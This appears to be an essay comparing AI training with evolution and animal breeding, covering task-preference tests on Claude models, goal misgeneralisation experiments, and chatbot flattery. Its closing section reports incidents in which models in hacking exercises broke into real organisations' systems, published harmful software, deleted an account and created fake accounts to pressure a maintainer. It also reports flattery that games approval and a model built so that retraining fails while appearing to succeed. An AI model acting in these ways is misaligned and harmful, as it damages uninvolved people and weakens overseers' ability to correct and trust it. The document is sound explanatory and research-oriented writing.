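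The first half of this argument is hard to check. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves say that biologists are still guessing how love and friendship evolved. They also point out that most animals never evolved anything like human friendship, so a small genome isn't enough to produce it. And they accept that gradient descent has some preference for simple solutions. In *The Standard Analogy*, Zack M. Davis's dialogue between an optimist and a pessimist about AI, the optimist builds her case on that preference. She says that if training finds roughly the simplest program that acts like a helpful assistant, that program may well be a helpful assistant. The pessimist replies that the system seems good to its developers because they optimised it to seem that way.

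If anything, direct editing strengthens the fit claim, because it lets training match behaviour to the training environment more closely than a genome could. Its effect on the aim claim is less clear. Training can instil a want without working through a genome, but it also has more room to produce the right behaviour without the want. On balance, direct editing seems to weaken neither claim.

### How much a correction contains

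Whether a squirrel survives the winter provides at most one bit of information about its genes, and survival depends heavily on luck. Yudkowsky and Soares estimate that selection could add only a few bits of information to our ancestors' genes in each generation. Gradient descent computes a separate correction for each of billions of parameters from every batch of text, so they conclude that it can learn more from a thousand batches than selection adds to genes in a thousand generations.

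This contrast is greatest in pretraining, where every small piece of text is a separate test with a known answer. The feedback in reinforcement learning can be much more like survival. A coding agent may make thousands of choices before it gets a single score for the finished program. The algorithm still calculates a change for every parameter, but all those changes depend on that one score, which doesn't identify which choices led to it.

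A training signal that carries more information should make drives fit the training environment better, including its faults. If a grader runs the same five tests on every program, a thousand detailed corrections can teach a network what those tests check, whereas a thousand lives and deaths might have taught an animal only something vague about programming. The richer signal therefore strengthens the claim that AI systems' drives fit their training environment, at least for pretraining.

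Reward can leave a network's aim undetermined, however many parameters the training algorithm adjusts. Suppose every door in the training mazes is red. A network could learn to reach doors or to reach red things, and one may be easier for it to learn, but the reward can't favour either. To separate the two objectives, someone has to put a blue door in the training mazes.

### Criteria that people choose and revise

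AI developers can choose and revise what training rewards, which nobody did for our ancestors. The optimist in *The Standard Analogy* compares fitness to a rare reward that gives no guidance on how to earn it, so evolution kept whatever odd drives worked. AI developers can give feedback on as many details as they like. They can also limit how far reinforcement learning moves a model from its pretrained behaviour, and often do. If they notice that a chatbot flatters people, they can change the grader and train again.

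The pessimist accepts that designers have this control but doubts that they know what they are asking for, since an optimiser often satisfies a criterion in a way its designer never considered. Animal breeders have had the same problem, though they have also had some great successes. The optimist agrees that such surprises happen but considers them an engineering problem and thinks a careful designer can learn to predict them.

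Retraining can also fail while appearing to succeed. In another experiment, Barzdukas and colleagues built a model that responded to dates in its tasks. Training on tasks from 2025 improved its work on those tasks, but it still did badly on tasks from 2026 and 2027. Further training on tasks from 2026 fixed that year but not 2027. The researchers designed the model to behave this way, so the experiment shows only that such a pattern is possible. But this pattern would be a problem for anyone who plans to correct a system's drives as faults appear.

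The designers' control makes the aim claim more plausible for AI systems than for animals, because designers can look for cases where a proxy differs from their intention and add those cases to training. But frequent changes to the training environment weaken the fit claim. A training run can go through several environments in a few months, and a system whose grader changed several times may keep drives that were rewarded only under an early version. The coin game suggests that the ordinary gradient can be slow to remove a settled habit. Animals also keep old drives, such as deer that still respond to a cat that vanished long ago.

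### Knowing what the designers want

Pope's strongest argument, in *Evolution is a bad analogy for AGI*, is that evolution could not have made people want genetic fitness, because no ancestral human had a concept of it. Selection can act only on differences between individuals, and if nobody could think about fitness, nobody differed in how much they valued it. This holds however hard or easy it may be to instil a want in general. Alex Turner, another AI researcher, made the point to Pope in terms of learning: if reward strengthens the thoughts that led to it, a person who never thinks about fitness can't come to value it.

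Hubinger and colleagues had also argued, in their paper on learned optimisation, that early humans could not discover DNA through their senses or see how their actions affected its spread. To make them want fitness, evolution would have had to encode a model of genetics and reproduction in their genes. Food and pain need far shorter descriptions in the genes because animals experience them directly.

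A language model can learn from written descriptions of how it should behave, which a genome can't contain and a squirrel can't read. Pretraining exposes the model to an immense amount of writing about what people want, including what AI developers want from their systems. Developers can also state their aims outright. In January 2026, Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models, which it uses in training. The document describes how Claude should act and explains why.

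This removes a major obstacle that animals faced. A faint want for descendants was useless to an ignorant animal, but a faint tendency to do what the developers intend can raise a model's reward straight away, because the model already has a fair idea of what they intend. The order differs too, since people's wants were in place long before anyone understood genetics, whereas a language model learns many of its concepts in pretraining, before most of the reinforcement learning that shapes its tendencies.

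Still, a model can represent an aim without having it. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI can predict or imitate friendly people without becoming friendly, just as a person can predict what drunk people will say without getting drunk. They compare a language model to someone shut in a box who learns to continue the conversations of very alien creatures. That person could become an expert on the creatures' values without sharing any of them.

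That is a good reason not to infer wanting from knowing, but it doesn't restore the argument from evolution. Nearly all of the selection that shaped humans happened before anyone could think about fitness, so humans' failure to want it is little evidence about a system that can think about its target from early on. But a model can represent other targets just as well. It has read about graders, tests and rewards, and reinforcement learning might strengthen an interest in those instead. So a model's knowledge of its designers' aims doesn't affect the fit claim. It makes the aim claim easier to believe for a model than for any animal, but it doesn't show which aim the model will have.

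### Comparing training with a lifetime of learning

Pope prefers to compare training with how one person's brain learns. A brain starts with innate rewards and adjusts billions of connections in response to experience, and an AI system likewise adjusts its parameters in response to loss and reward. On this view, evolution corresponds to the work of AI researchers, who choose the network's design and rewards and then leave the learning to training.

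In *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, published in Asterisk, Adam Marblestone describes a theory by Steve Byrnes, a physicist who became an AI safety researcher. Byrnes divides the brain into a learning subsystem, which includes the cortex and knows little at birth, and a mostly fixed steering subsystem, which includes the hypothalamus and brainstem and supplies rewards for things like warmth, play and company.

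The steering subsystem can't understand a concept such as "a scientist I admire", but people feel ashamed when they make a mistake in front of such a person. Byrnes suggests that some circuits learn to predict how the steering subsystem is about to react, and that these circuits link learned concepts to the innate reaction. An old instinct could then respond to things our ancestors never encountered. Marblestone says the theory is far from validated in its details, but he cites some supporting evidence, including a 2023 study of the mouse brain. It found a disproportionate number of cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, as one would expect if much of the brain's detailed evolved design were in the steering subsystem.

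If people are the right comparison, the link between training and values looks fairly close. Pope observes that people's values have a lot in common with what they have found rewarding. Someone who grew up loving dogs won't want a future without dogs, and he doubts that great power would change that. But he doesn't think people want reward as such. Most people wouldn't press a button that gave them the greatest possible reward but killed a member of their family. The human case therefore supports the fit claim and counts against one version of the aim claim, that learners want the reward itself.

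Pope also compares ancient and modern people to two separate training runs in different environments, since a child born today learns from today's surroundings. On this view, a difference between them doesn't show what happens when one trained system meets something new. Pope therefore rejects the usual story that evolution trained people for the savannah and that they then moved to a world of ice cream. The argument seems right about tastes that people learn, such as a love of video games. It is less convincing about sweetness, because evolution supplied the reward itself, and an adult forager would very likely enjoy ice cream at the first taste. It doesn't apply to the jewel beetles unless young males learn what a female looks like.

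Pope also prefers the comparison because there have been billions of human lifetimes, whereas humans evolved only once, but this reason is weaker than it seems. Those billions of people share nearly the same innate rewards, so they are not independent tests, and evolution has produced drives in a great many species, so it offers far more than one case. He makes a stronger point when he says that we can watch children learn, and even run experiments, while we have to reconstruct the conditions our ancestors faced.

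A language model doesn't fit the human pattern very well either. As Marblestone notes, developers don't train language models with anything like the brain's arrangement of a learner and a built-in teacher. Children also don't begin by learning to predict a huge collection of text. Some people reverse Pope's comparison. Buckman, in *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution*, compares gradient descent to human evolution, and human learning to in-context learning, in which a model learns from the text in front of it without changing its parameters. *Natural selection vs gradient descent*, a question posted on LessWrong, leans towards Pope's side, on the grounds that people choose a network's design and starting values, as natural selection chose the brain's, so gradient descent is more like the learning rules that selection built into the brain. Each comparison is partly right. Pretraining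 resembles evolution because it happens before the system has any users, and it resembles a lifetime of learning because it adjusts the network itself.

Yudkowsky and Soares's conclusion doesn't depend on choosing between these comparisons. They list differences between natural selection and gradient descent, but describe both as optimisers that blindly adjust inner parameters to get a required outward behaviour. Any process that shapes a mind according to its behaviour, including learning within a lifetime, can produce proxies, because the mind may behave well for some reason other than the intended one. If an engineer had designed people 100,000 years ago and made gossip rewarding so that they would keep track of their allies, she might be surprised to find them now following the divorces of film stars they will never meet, even though she chose the reward and it still works as she built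 it.

This answer shows that proxies can arise. None of the differences between training and evolution guarantees that a system will want what its trainers selected for, and Pope's own example of the button shows that human learners don't simply want their reward. But the answer doesn't show how far proxies stray, which is what the dispute is mostly about. The film stars are still people, and the dog lover still wants dogs, so those proxies haven't strayed completely. How close a trained network's proxies stay to the intended target depends on the details of its training, such as whether it included a blue door. Pope at first gave human learning about 60 per cent of the weight in judging such questions and human evolution about 4 per cent, but he later added a note to the essay saying he had shifted a good deal of weight to results from machine learning itself.

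## Do animals bred for a job want the job, and do AI systems prefer the tasks they were trained on?

A developer decides what training rewards, much as a farmer decides which hens to breed from. In January 2026 a critic of Yudkowsky and Soares proposed selective breeding as a better comparison for training than natural selection, because breeders choose both what to select for and the conditions the animals live in. Developers likewise choose the texts, tasks and graders that shape a model.

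On this view, dogs should be judged by how they treat people, because people kept the dogs that were useful or good company. Most dogs do well on this test. They have lower levels of stress hormones than wolves, and many breeds rarely attack anyone unprovoked. It doesn't matter that dogs don't try to have as many puppies as possible. Similarly, a model that doesn't chase reward wherever it can get it may still have learned what its developers rewarded.

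The critic admitted several weaknesses in the comparison. Being fond of people is different from wanting what is good for them, and a dog with superhuman powers might replace its owners with ones who play more. Breeding is also cruder than gradient descent. Learning in a brain is more like gradient descent than breeding is, but nobody can choose a brain's rewards. The critic thought no analogy could replace experiments on AI systems.

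Breeders also control less than the proposal implies. An animal must survive and be fertile before anyone can breed it, so breeding adds a human criterion to natural selection without replacing it. Dogs may have started out as wolves that tolerated people well enough to feed on human rubbish, long before anyone bred them on purpose. The closest parallel in a language model is pretraining, which gives the model many tendencies before developers start rewarding particular behaviour.

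### Foxes bred for tameness

In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began breeding silver foxes on a farm in Siberia. He and his colleague Lyudmila Trut tested how young foxes reacted to a person and bred from the tamest, at most about one male in twenty and one female in five. They limited the foxes' contact with people so that any tameness would come from breeding. In a 1999 account, Trut reported that 18 per cent of the pups in the tenth generation belonged to an "elite" class that whimpered for attention and licked the experimenters, and that the share had since risen to 70 to 80 per cent.

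These foxes seek people out, so in this case breeders got a drive very close to the one they selected for. The test probably helped, because it measured almost exactly what Belyaev wanted. Foxes are very unlikely to be friendly to a stranger's hand, generation after generation, for a reason unrelated to people.

The experiment became famous for another reason, because some of the tame foxes had floppy ears, curly tails or white patches, as many dogs do. Biologists took this as evidence of a "domestication syndrome", a set of traits that appears when people select for tameness alone. Lord, Larson and colleagues (*The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome*, 2019) traced Belyaev's foxes to eastern Canada, where fur farmers had been breeding them since the nineteenth century. They concluded that biologists had overstated both the results of the experiment and how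 widespread the syndrome is among domestic animals.

According to ScienceAlert, the critics accept that Belyaev bred tamer foxes. They doubt that his foxes started out wild and that the other traits reliably come with tameness. *Defining the Domestication Syndrome*, a published reply, accepts some of the critics' points about the foxes' origins but argues that their criteria for a domestication trait are too strict. Given this dispute, the foxes are poor evidence that selecting for one disposition must bring a fixed set of other traits with it.

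### Sheepdogs, hungry chickens and violent hens

Sheepdogs herd using part of the wolf's hunting behavior. Wolves stare at their prey, stalk it, chase it, bite it and kill it. Breeders of border collies strengthened the first three steps and weakened the last two. Collies in towns often stalk and circle children, cyclists or cars instead of sheep. This is no use to a shepherd, and chasing a car can kill the dog.

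The collie therefore seems to want to herd, rather than to get the flock safely into its pen. Shepherds have a traditional command, "That'll do", to call the dog off when the work is finished. Most of this evidence comes from owners and trainers, however, and not every collie behaves this way. Breeding for a job makes the matching drive more likely but doesn't guarantee it. In a 2022 study, Kathleen Morrill and colleagues surveyed the owners of more than 18,000 dogs and found that breed explained only about 9 per cent of the variation in behaviour between individual dogs.

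Breeding can also strengthen a drive that nobody had in mind. Geneticists predict the result of one round of breeding with the breeder's equation:

*R* = *h*²*S*

Here *S* is how far the chosen parents exceed the flock's average, *h*² is heritability (roughly, the share of the variation that parents pass on), and *R* is how far the average rises in the next generation. Suppose young chickens average 2,000 grams, the chosen parents weighed 2,300 grams at that age, and heritability is 0.3. The offspring will average 2,090 grams. The same genes often affect several traits. If the genes that add 100 grams of weight also make a bird want 5 more grams of food a day, then even though nobody measured appetite, this round of breeding raises it by 4.5 grams a day.

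Something like this happened to meat chickens, which breeders have selected for fast growth for decades. The birds that people eat live for only about six weeks, so a huge appetite suits the farmer. Their parents have to live long enough to breed, and if they eat as much as they want, they become obese and lame and produce fewer chicks. Farmers therefore ration their food. Savory, Maros and Rutter reported in 1993 that rationed parent birds ate only a quarter to a half of what they would have eaten freely and were hungry all the time.

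Nobody planned this hunger, but hungrier birds grew faster and became parents more often, so breeders were selecting for it. It is therefore not a by-product in the biologist's sense. The hunger supports the fit claim because it helped birds meet the breeders' criterion, but it counts against the version of the aim claim about what designers intended.

The results of breeding laying hens depend heavily on what the breeder measures. A hen in a shared cage can lay more eggs than her neighbours partly by pecking them and keeping them from the food, so choosing the best individual layers can favour aggressive hens. In an experiment that began in 1982, the geneticist William Muir kept related hens together, left their beaks untrimmed, and selected or rejected each family as a group according to its survival and egg production. Yearly deaths fell from 68 per cent in the second generation to about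 9 per cent in the fourth, roughly the rate among unselected hens that lived alone. Eggs per hen rose from 91 to 237.

Muir's hens stopped killing one another, although he selected for survival and eggs rather than gentleness. Farmers who select individual birds also want many eggs, but their measure rewards a hen for harming others, while Muir's didn't. A developer who scores each AI agent in a team only on its own output might make the same mistake as those farmers, though we can't tell from hens how often that happens.

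### Turning choices into a ranking

People can find out what a hen wants by letting her choose, for example between a dust bath and more food. Anthropic has run similar tests on its Claude models and published the results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. For Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, Anthropic wrote tasks that varied in difficulty, topic, type and likely effect on the world, then showed the model two at a time and told it to complete whichever it preferred.

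To turn these choices into a ranking, Anthropic used Elo ratings, which chess federations use to rank players. Each task has a rating, *R*. The ratings of tasks A and B give the expected chance that the model will choose A:

*E*<sub>A</sub> = 1 / (1 + 10<sup>(*R*<sub>B</sub> − *R*<sub>A</sub>)/400</sup>)

After the choice, A's rating changes by *K*(*S*<sub>A</sub> − *E*<sub>A</sub>), where *S*<sub>A</sub> is 1 if the model chose A and 0 if it chose B. The constant *K* controls how much a single choice counts. Suppose *K* is 32 and both tasks start at 1,000. If the model chooses writing a poem over tidying a spreadsheet, the poem's rating rises to 1,016 and the spreadsheet's falls to 984. If the poem had started at 1,400, the same choice would have added only about 3 points, because the model was already expected to choose the poem.

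*Do LLMs have stable preferences* repeats the experiment on other terms and uses a Bradley–Terry model instead. This model assumes the same relationship between ratings and choices, but finds the ratings that best fit all the choices at once, so the order of the comparisons doesn't matter.

Either method produces a ranking even if the model has no consistent order of preference. If a model chose poems over spreadsheets, spreadsheets over riddles and riddles over poems, all three would get similar ratings. The rankings also rely on a small sample of the possible choices. Anthropic's 2026 test used 3,640 tasks and 50 rounds. If each task had one opponent per round, the model made 91,000 choices, which cover at most 1.4 per cent of the 6.6 million possible pairs.

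A ranking also can't show whether the model wants to do any of the tasks, because one task would rank first even if the model disliked them all. For Opus 4, Anthropic therefore included "opt out" tasks such as "Do nothing" and treated their average rating as neutral.

### What the models chose

Opus 4's strongest preference was against harmful tasks. It rated 87.2 per cent of them below opting out, compared with only 7.9 per cent of beneficial tasks. Its favourites included designing a cheap water filter for disaster areas and writing a monologue for a time traveller. The lowest-rated tasks included making a lethal virus and sabotaging nuclear power plants.

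Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, adds a second kind of test. Anthropic wrote groups of tasks that differed in only one respect, such as how much was at stake, and recorded how often Mythos 5.1 preferred each version to other tasks from a fixed set. This makes it easier to tell, for example, whether a model likes difficult tasks or just likes mathematics, which is often difficult.

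| | Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful tasks | Strong aversion | Strong aversion |
| Difficulty | Weak preference for easier tasks | Slight preference for harder tasks |
| Freedom | Preferred open invitations to fixed tasks | Preferred to influence the result and, slightly, the method |
| Subject | No consistent preference | AI alignment and introspection, urgent mathematics, urgent creative and personal help |

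The two tests used different tasks, so some of these differences may come from the tests rather than the models. But tests of several recent models also found differences between them. For example, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Opus 5 liked inventing languages but Mythos 5.1 did not, while Claude Sonnet 5 preferred tasks involving everyday emergencies and debugging before a deadline. All the models ranked revenge, sabotage, harassment or manipulation at the bottom. Claude Mythos 5.2 followed in November 2026, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, found few surprises in its welfare assessment.

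Helpfulness strongly predicts these choices. *Task Preferences*, a summary of Anthropic's test of the earlier Claude Mythos Preview, lists a task's helpfulness, harmlessness and difficulty as the strongest predictors across all the models tested. Anthropic also asked Mythos 5.1 to choose between being more helpful and changes to its own circumstances, such as being able to end conversations. It chose the change in 25 per cent of cases, compared with 14 to 41 per cent for other models. In 71 per cent of the responses that chose a change, the model reasoned that the change would also benefit users. Mythos 5.1 almost never chose a change to its circumstances when the alternative was preventing anything worse than brief annoyance to people.

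These models do seem to prefer their job, if that job is being a helpful assistant that avoids harm. This matches the stated purpose of their later training, which is to make Claude behave as its constitution describes. It's less clear that they prefer the particular tasks they practiced most in training. If frequent practice created a liking, we might expect a model trained heavily on code to prefer coding, but Opus 4 had no consistent preference between types of task. Anthropic also describes one of Mythos 5.1's strongest preferences, a liking for invention, as further removed from what models encounter in training. A better test would compare each task's rating with how often similar tasks appeared in training and how well the model scored on them, but outsiders can't do this because Anthropic's training data is proprietary.

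### When the preference is itself a trained answer

Mythos 5.1 itself often raises an objection to such tests. When Anthropic interviewed it about its circumstances, 93.9 per cent of its responses included a warning that it might be answering positively only because of its training. Anthropic doubts that this reflects advanced self-awareness and suggests that the model may have learned the warning from texts about how training could distort self-reports. When Anthropic showed a draft of its assessment to three instances of the model, all three objected to the passage on this point.

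A preference that comes from training can still be real, just as a collie's urge to herd is real even though it comes from breeding. But two kinds of training could produce the same answers when a model is asked what it prefers. One would give the model a lasting disposition to help people. The other would only teach it that a good assistant picks the helpful option when asked, which needn't have much effect on what it does elsewhere.

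Consistent answers can't settle whether a model has a preference or is only reciting one, because thorough training could make a recited answer just as stable. Mythos 5.1's views stayed much the same across repeated interviews, and when interviewers pushed it towards positive or negative answers, its ratings differed by only 0.69 points on a seven-point scale. On other questions, what a model has just read can change its answer a great deal. Mowshowitz notes in *Claude Opus 5* that Opus 5 put the chance that it deserves moral consideration at 41 per cent, but at 15 to 35 per cent after it had read Anthropic's internal documents.

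Better evidence comes from behaviour that nobody presents as a question about preferences. Anthropic had Opus 4 talk with 850 simulated users and let it end any conversation. It left early most often when users asked for harmful or sexual content or tried to violate someone's privacy, and least often when they wanted help with code, legal questions or explanations of concepts. This agrees with its choices between tasks. But Anthropic trains its models to refuse harmful requests, and leaving a conversation is close to refusing, so the agreement is weaker evidence about whether the model is drawn to useful work.

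The moods that models express during real work also suggest that they may want to get the job done. Anthropic used an automated tool to grade about 20,000 of Mythos 5.1's conversations on its chat service and a similar number on its coding service. The model expressed negative emotion in 1.5 per cent of the chats, and about nine-tenths of those involved a failed task. It did so in 0.7 per cent of the coding conversations, all of them linked to failure. But a model that had learned to sound sorry when it makes mistakes would show the same pattern.

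A more convincing test would make the subject work for what it prefers or give something up to get it. Researchers measure how much hens want something by putting it behind heavier and heavier doors that the hens must push through. Mythos 5.1 faced a similar choice when it had to weigh changes to its own circumstances against being more helpful or preventing harm. But Anthropic could hardly carry out many of those trades, since the harms to be prevented included a large cyberattack, and a model gives up nothing by choosing nobly in a hypothetical case. Experimenters could instead offer small trades and honour them, such as a more interesting next task in return for finishing a dull one properly.

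### Is it wrong to build a willing servant?

Some philosophers ask whether developers should make a system that wants its job, if they can. The question matters only if the system's interests count morally, which remains disputed. Steve Petersen argues in *The Ethics of Robot Servitude* (2007) that building robots that want to do our chores could be permissible, even if they are persons. A robot that loves doing laundry gets what it wants by doing it, so it isn't like a slave, whose master overrides his wishes. Petersen answers the objection that someone else installed the desire by pointing out that we don't choose our first desires either. They come from genes and upbringing, and we still regard them as our own.

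Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza reply in *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom* (2020) that satisfying a being's desires isn't enough. They imagine a conscious probe designed to want to dive into the Sun to collect a little data. It goes gladly, but its makers have made it value its own life far too little. Schwitzgebel and Garza think an AI system with the moral standing of a human should be able to appreciate its own worth and to reconsider the values it started with, including its wish to serve.

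Petersen's comparison with upbringing is strongest for people who could later have rejected what their parents taught them, so it gives some support to Schwitzgebel and Garza's demand for freedom to reconsider. That freedom would be hard to verify in a system whose training also shaped how it talks about itself. In interviews, Mythos 5.1 accepted monitoring and further training, but said it would not consent to training that directly shaped its reports about its own welfare.

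Petersen's defence also depends on designers creating wants that the job will satisfy. But breeders gave the parents of meat chickens an appetite that farmers can't satisfy without making them ill. A model with a strong drive to finish tasks could be in a similar position if users often gave it impossible tasks.

As a precaution, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman have suggested running AI systems in better conditions than their training led them to expect. Developers could make training tasks slightly harder or more ambiguous than the ones users bring, so that most of a system's work for users would come as a pleasant surprise. This deliberately creates a gap between training and use, but one meant to favour the system.

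Anthropic's results for Mythos 5.1 leave it unclear whether easier work would be better for the model. During training, it expressed distress mainly on tasks that were difficult or whose answers were hard to check, but it slightly preferred harder tasks when it could choose. Both results could reflect a liking for challenge, since people who like crosswords also groan over them. But if either the distress or the choice is only a trained way of talking, developers who rely on it could make the work worse for the system while trying to improve it.

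## What do trained systems pursue when they leave their training environment?

Different drives can lead to the same choices in one environment, so telling them apart requires changing the system's surroundings and seeing what it still pursues. Researchers have done this with game-playing agents. It also happened by accident in 2026, when language models in hacking exercises reached real companies' systems.

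### The barn painter

On the If Anyone Builds It website, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine that someone has trained an AI to paint a barn red. The AI may have come to like smooth movements of its arm, approving looks from the owner, or bright colours, and most likely it has many such preferences at once. Any of them would get the barn painted, so the owner can't tell them apart by watching. They would lead to different behaviour if something changed, for example:

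| What the painter likes | The owner now wants a grey barn | The owner goes away for a week |
|---|---|---|
| Red barns | Tries to paint it red anyway | Finishes the barn |
| Approving looks | Paints it grey | Stops painting |
| Bright colours | Looks for something else to paint | Finishes the barn, then starts on the fence |
| Smooth arm movements | Paints it grey | Carries on after the barn is finished |
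| Doing what the owner wants | Paints it grey | Finishes the barn and stops |

Yudkowsky and Soares add that a system can leave its training environment without anyone moving it. They describe its behaviour as a balance between many inner forces, which depends partly on its intelligence and what it encounters. A system that became much smarter, or gained more control over its surroundings, might settle into a new balance, as people did when they became able to choose what to eat.

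The argument doesn't show which set of drives is likely. The last row of the table fits the training as well as the others, and anyone can think of more rival motives to add. Some motives may be much easier to learn than others, and only experiments can show which.

### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) reported the first such experiments in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They used CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent earned a reward of 10 for touching the coin and nothing for anything else. A program generated many different levels, so the agent couldn't succeed by memorising a route. But during training the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall, so going for the coin and going right earned the same reward.

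Once the agent was trained, Langosco and colleagues put the coin in random places that it could reach. The agent still dodged enemies and jumped over obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end of the level. The researchers call this *goal misgeneralisation* and distinguish it from a capability failure, in which the agent dies or gets stuck.

The agent's score can hide the fact that it doesn't seek out the coin, because the coin is often on its way to the right. In a replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the coin in 59.13 per cent of the test levels and a baseline agent got it in 55.50 per cent. The small difference may only mean that the trained agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

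An agent that runs to the end of the level may be pursuing movement to the right or pursuing the wall. To find out which, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times, and every time it went through and kept going right. The system also had a critic, which estimates how much reward will follow and helps train the component that acts. The critic gave its highest estimates just before the agent passed the wall, and whether a coin was visible made no clear difference. One training run had therefore produced two different proxies in the same system, moving right and reaching the wall, so it is risky to assume that a trained network has a single goal.

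Calling something a wrong goal also assumes that the system has a goal. Langosco and colleagues test this by comparing two explanations of a path τ that the system takes:

*p*<sub>agt</sub>(τ) = Σ<sub>*R*</sub> *p*(τ | *R*) *η*(*R*)

*p*<sub>dev</sub>(τ) = Σ<sub>*d*</sub> *p*(τ | *d*) *η*(*d*)

The first sum adds up how likely the path would be if the system were pursuing each possible goal *R*, weighted by how plausible that goal was beforehand, *η*(*R*). The second sum does the same for fixed rules *d* that pursue no goal. An agent has misgeneralised its goal if its reward is low and *p*<sub>agt</sub> is on average greater than *p*<sub>dev</sub>. In a small grid world, one path to the place where the goal had been in training was about 8 million times more likely if the system was pursuing a goal than if it was following a fixed rule. When a system got stuck after starting from a new square,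 the fixed-rule explanation was more likely. The sums quickly become impossible to compute for larger systems, so in CoinRun and in language models people have to judge by looking at the behaviour.

### Keys, cheese and moved coins

In another game from the same paper, the agent behaved more like the squirrel. It needed keys to open chests, and only opening chests earned a reward. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so another key was always useful. The researchers then tested the agent with twice as many keys as chests. It still went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, though half the keys were useless. Sometimes it even tried to collect the keys shown in the corner of the screen, which only displayed those it already had. Langosco and colleagues suggest that keys were easier to learn from than chests because they came up more often, and they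 compare this with people's taste for rich food.

In CoinRun, misgeneralisation fell greatly when the researchers placed the coin at random in just 2 per cent of the training levels, and it fell further with more randomness. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) with coins scattered over the last fifth of each level. That was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere in a level, even where none had appeared in training.

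The variety has to be of the right kind. Training on a huge number of different levels didn't help while the coin stayed in the same place. A little variety isn't always enough either. When Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese near one corner of a maze, it still used the corner as a guide unless the region where the cheese could appear was quite large. A designer therefore needs to know, or guess, which feature to vary. This is easy with a coin, because a person can see both the coin and the wall, but it is harder to list everything that accompanies a high score on a programming task.

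Shah and colleagues also found a case in the language model Gopher. They showed it ten worked examples of sums with two unknown quantities, in which the correct response was to ask for the missing values and then calculate. Given a sum with no unknowns, Gopher still asked a needless question first, such as what 6 was. It had learned this from examples in its prompt, without any change to its parameters, so this is only loosely a case of training. The experiment with Alice and Bob did change a model's parameters, but it used dispositions that the researchers had built in.

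### Flattery and approval

Chatbots sometimes flatter users, though nobody set out to build them that way. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies* that the training data never separated two targets, doing what helps people and doing what makes them say it helped. In 2023, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found evidence of how flattery arises. People comparing two answers were more likely to prefer the one that matched the user's views, and both people and the models that imitate their preferences sometimes chose a well-written flattering answer over a correct one.

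In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, within days of releasing it, because the chatbot had begun to praise almost anything users told it. OpenAI later explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this and other changes had weakened the reward signal that had limited flattery. The episode is close to an experiment on whether AI systems' drives fit their training environment, since the behaviour changed after OpenAI changed the rewards, though several things changed at once.

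Models still flatter users. Later in 2025, Myra Cheng and colleagues reported that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often than people did. Participants in their experiments rated the flattering answers as better and were more willing to use the flattering model again.

Flattery still earns approval outside training, so it is a different kind of failure from the one in CoinRun. Langosco and colleagues use "goal misgeneralisation" only for agents that score badly on the reward they were trained on. A chatbot that users like for flattering them scores well, and the fault lies in the reward. Flattery is therefore more like the hunger of meat chickens, which helped the birds score well on the breeders' measure, than like a turtle hatchling's crawl towards a hotel. It supports the claim that AI systems' drives fit their training environment and counts against the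 claim that models aim at what their designers intended. It would be a mismatch only if the model kept flattering people where flattery no longer won approval.

### Models that reached real systems

A common test of hacking skill is the capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model has to retrieve a hidden piece of data, the "flag", from a practice network. In September 2026 Anthropic published *An Alignment Assessment of Recent Cybersecurity Incidents*, about four cases in which Claude models doing such exercises got into real organisations' systems. The models had been told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left a connection open. They were also running without the safeguards Anthropic puts on its released products.

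- Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software in a public software library. Fifteen outside machines installed it, and the model went on to enter a security company's live database.
- Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target. It noted that the company was real, but downloaded its users' data and deleted an account.
- An unreleased research model lost its practice target when the machine shut down automatically. It decided that the internet it could reach was a replica and broke into a stranger's system, then stopped when it recognised the name of a real company.
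- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable. It tried to abandon the exercise, but the command for doing so didn't work, and it later got into an outside machine.

Anthropic had disclosed three of these cases on 30 July, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It then described them as closer to operational failures, because the models seemed to believe their targets were part of the exercise. By September it thought it had relied too heavily on the models' stated beliefs.

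The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had its own incident in July. It had deliberately left internet access on, as was then its normal practice. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went beyond the scope of the exercise in nine of 43 runs. In the worst of them, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) says that this caused no real-world harm. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) points out that the institute had not told the models to stay off the internet. The models therefore had to infer some of the limits. But a model should not deceive an uninvolved stranger,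 even when no rule forbids it.

### Did the models believe that it was all a simulation?

During one run, Mythos 5 repeatedly described the real internet as a simulation. Anthropic then showed each piece of evidence from the run, in isolation, to separate copies of the model, and the copies judged 79 per cent of it to come from real systems. During the run, the model clearly treated incoming evidence as real in only about 1 per cent of its steps. It could evidently recognise signs that a system was real, but it interpreted them differently in the middle of the task.

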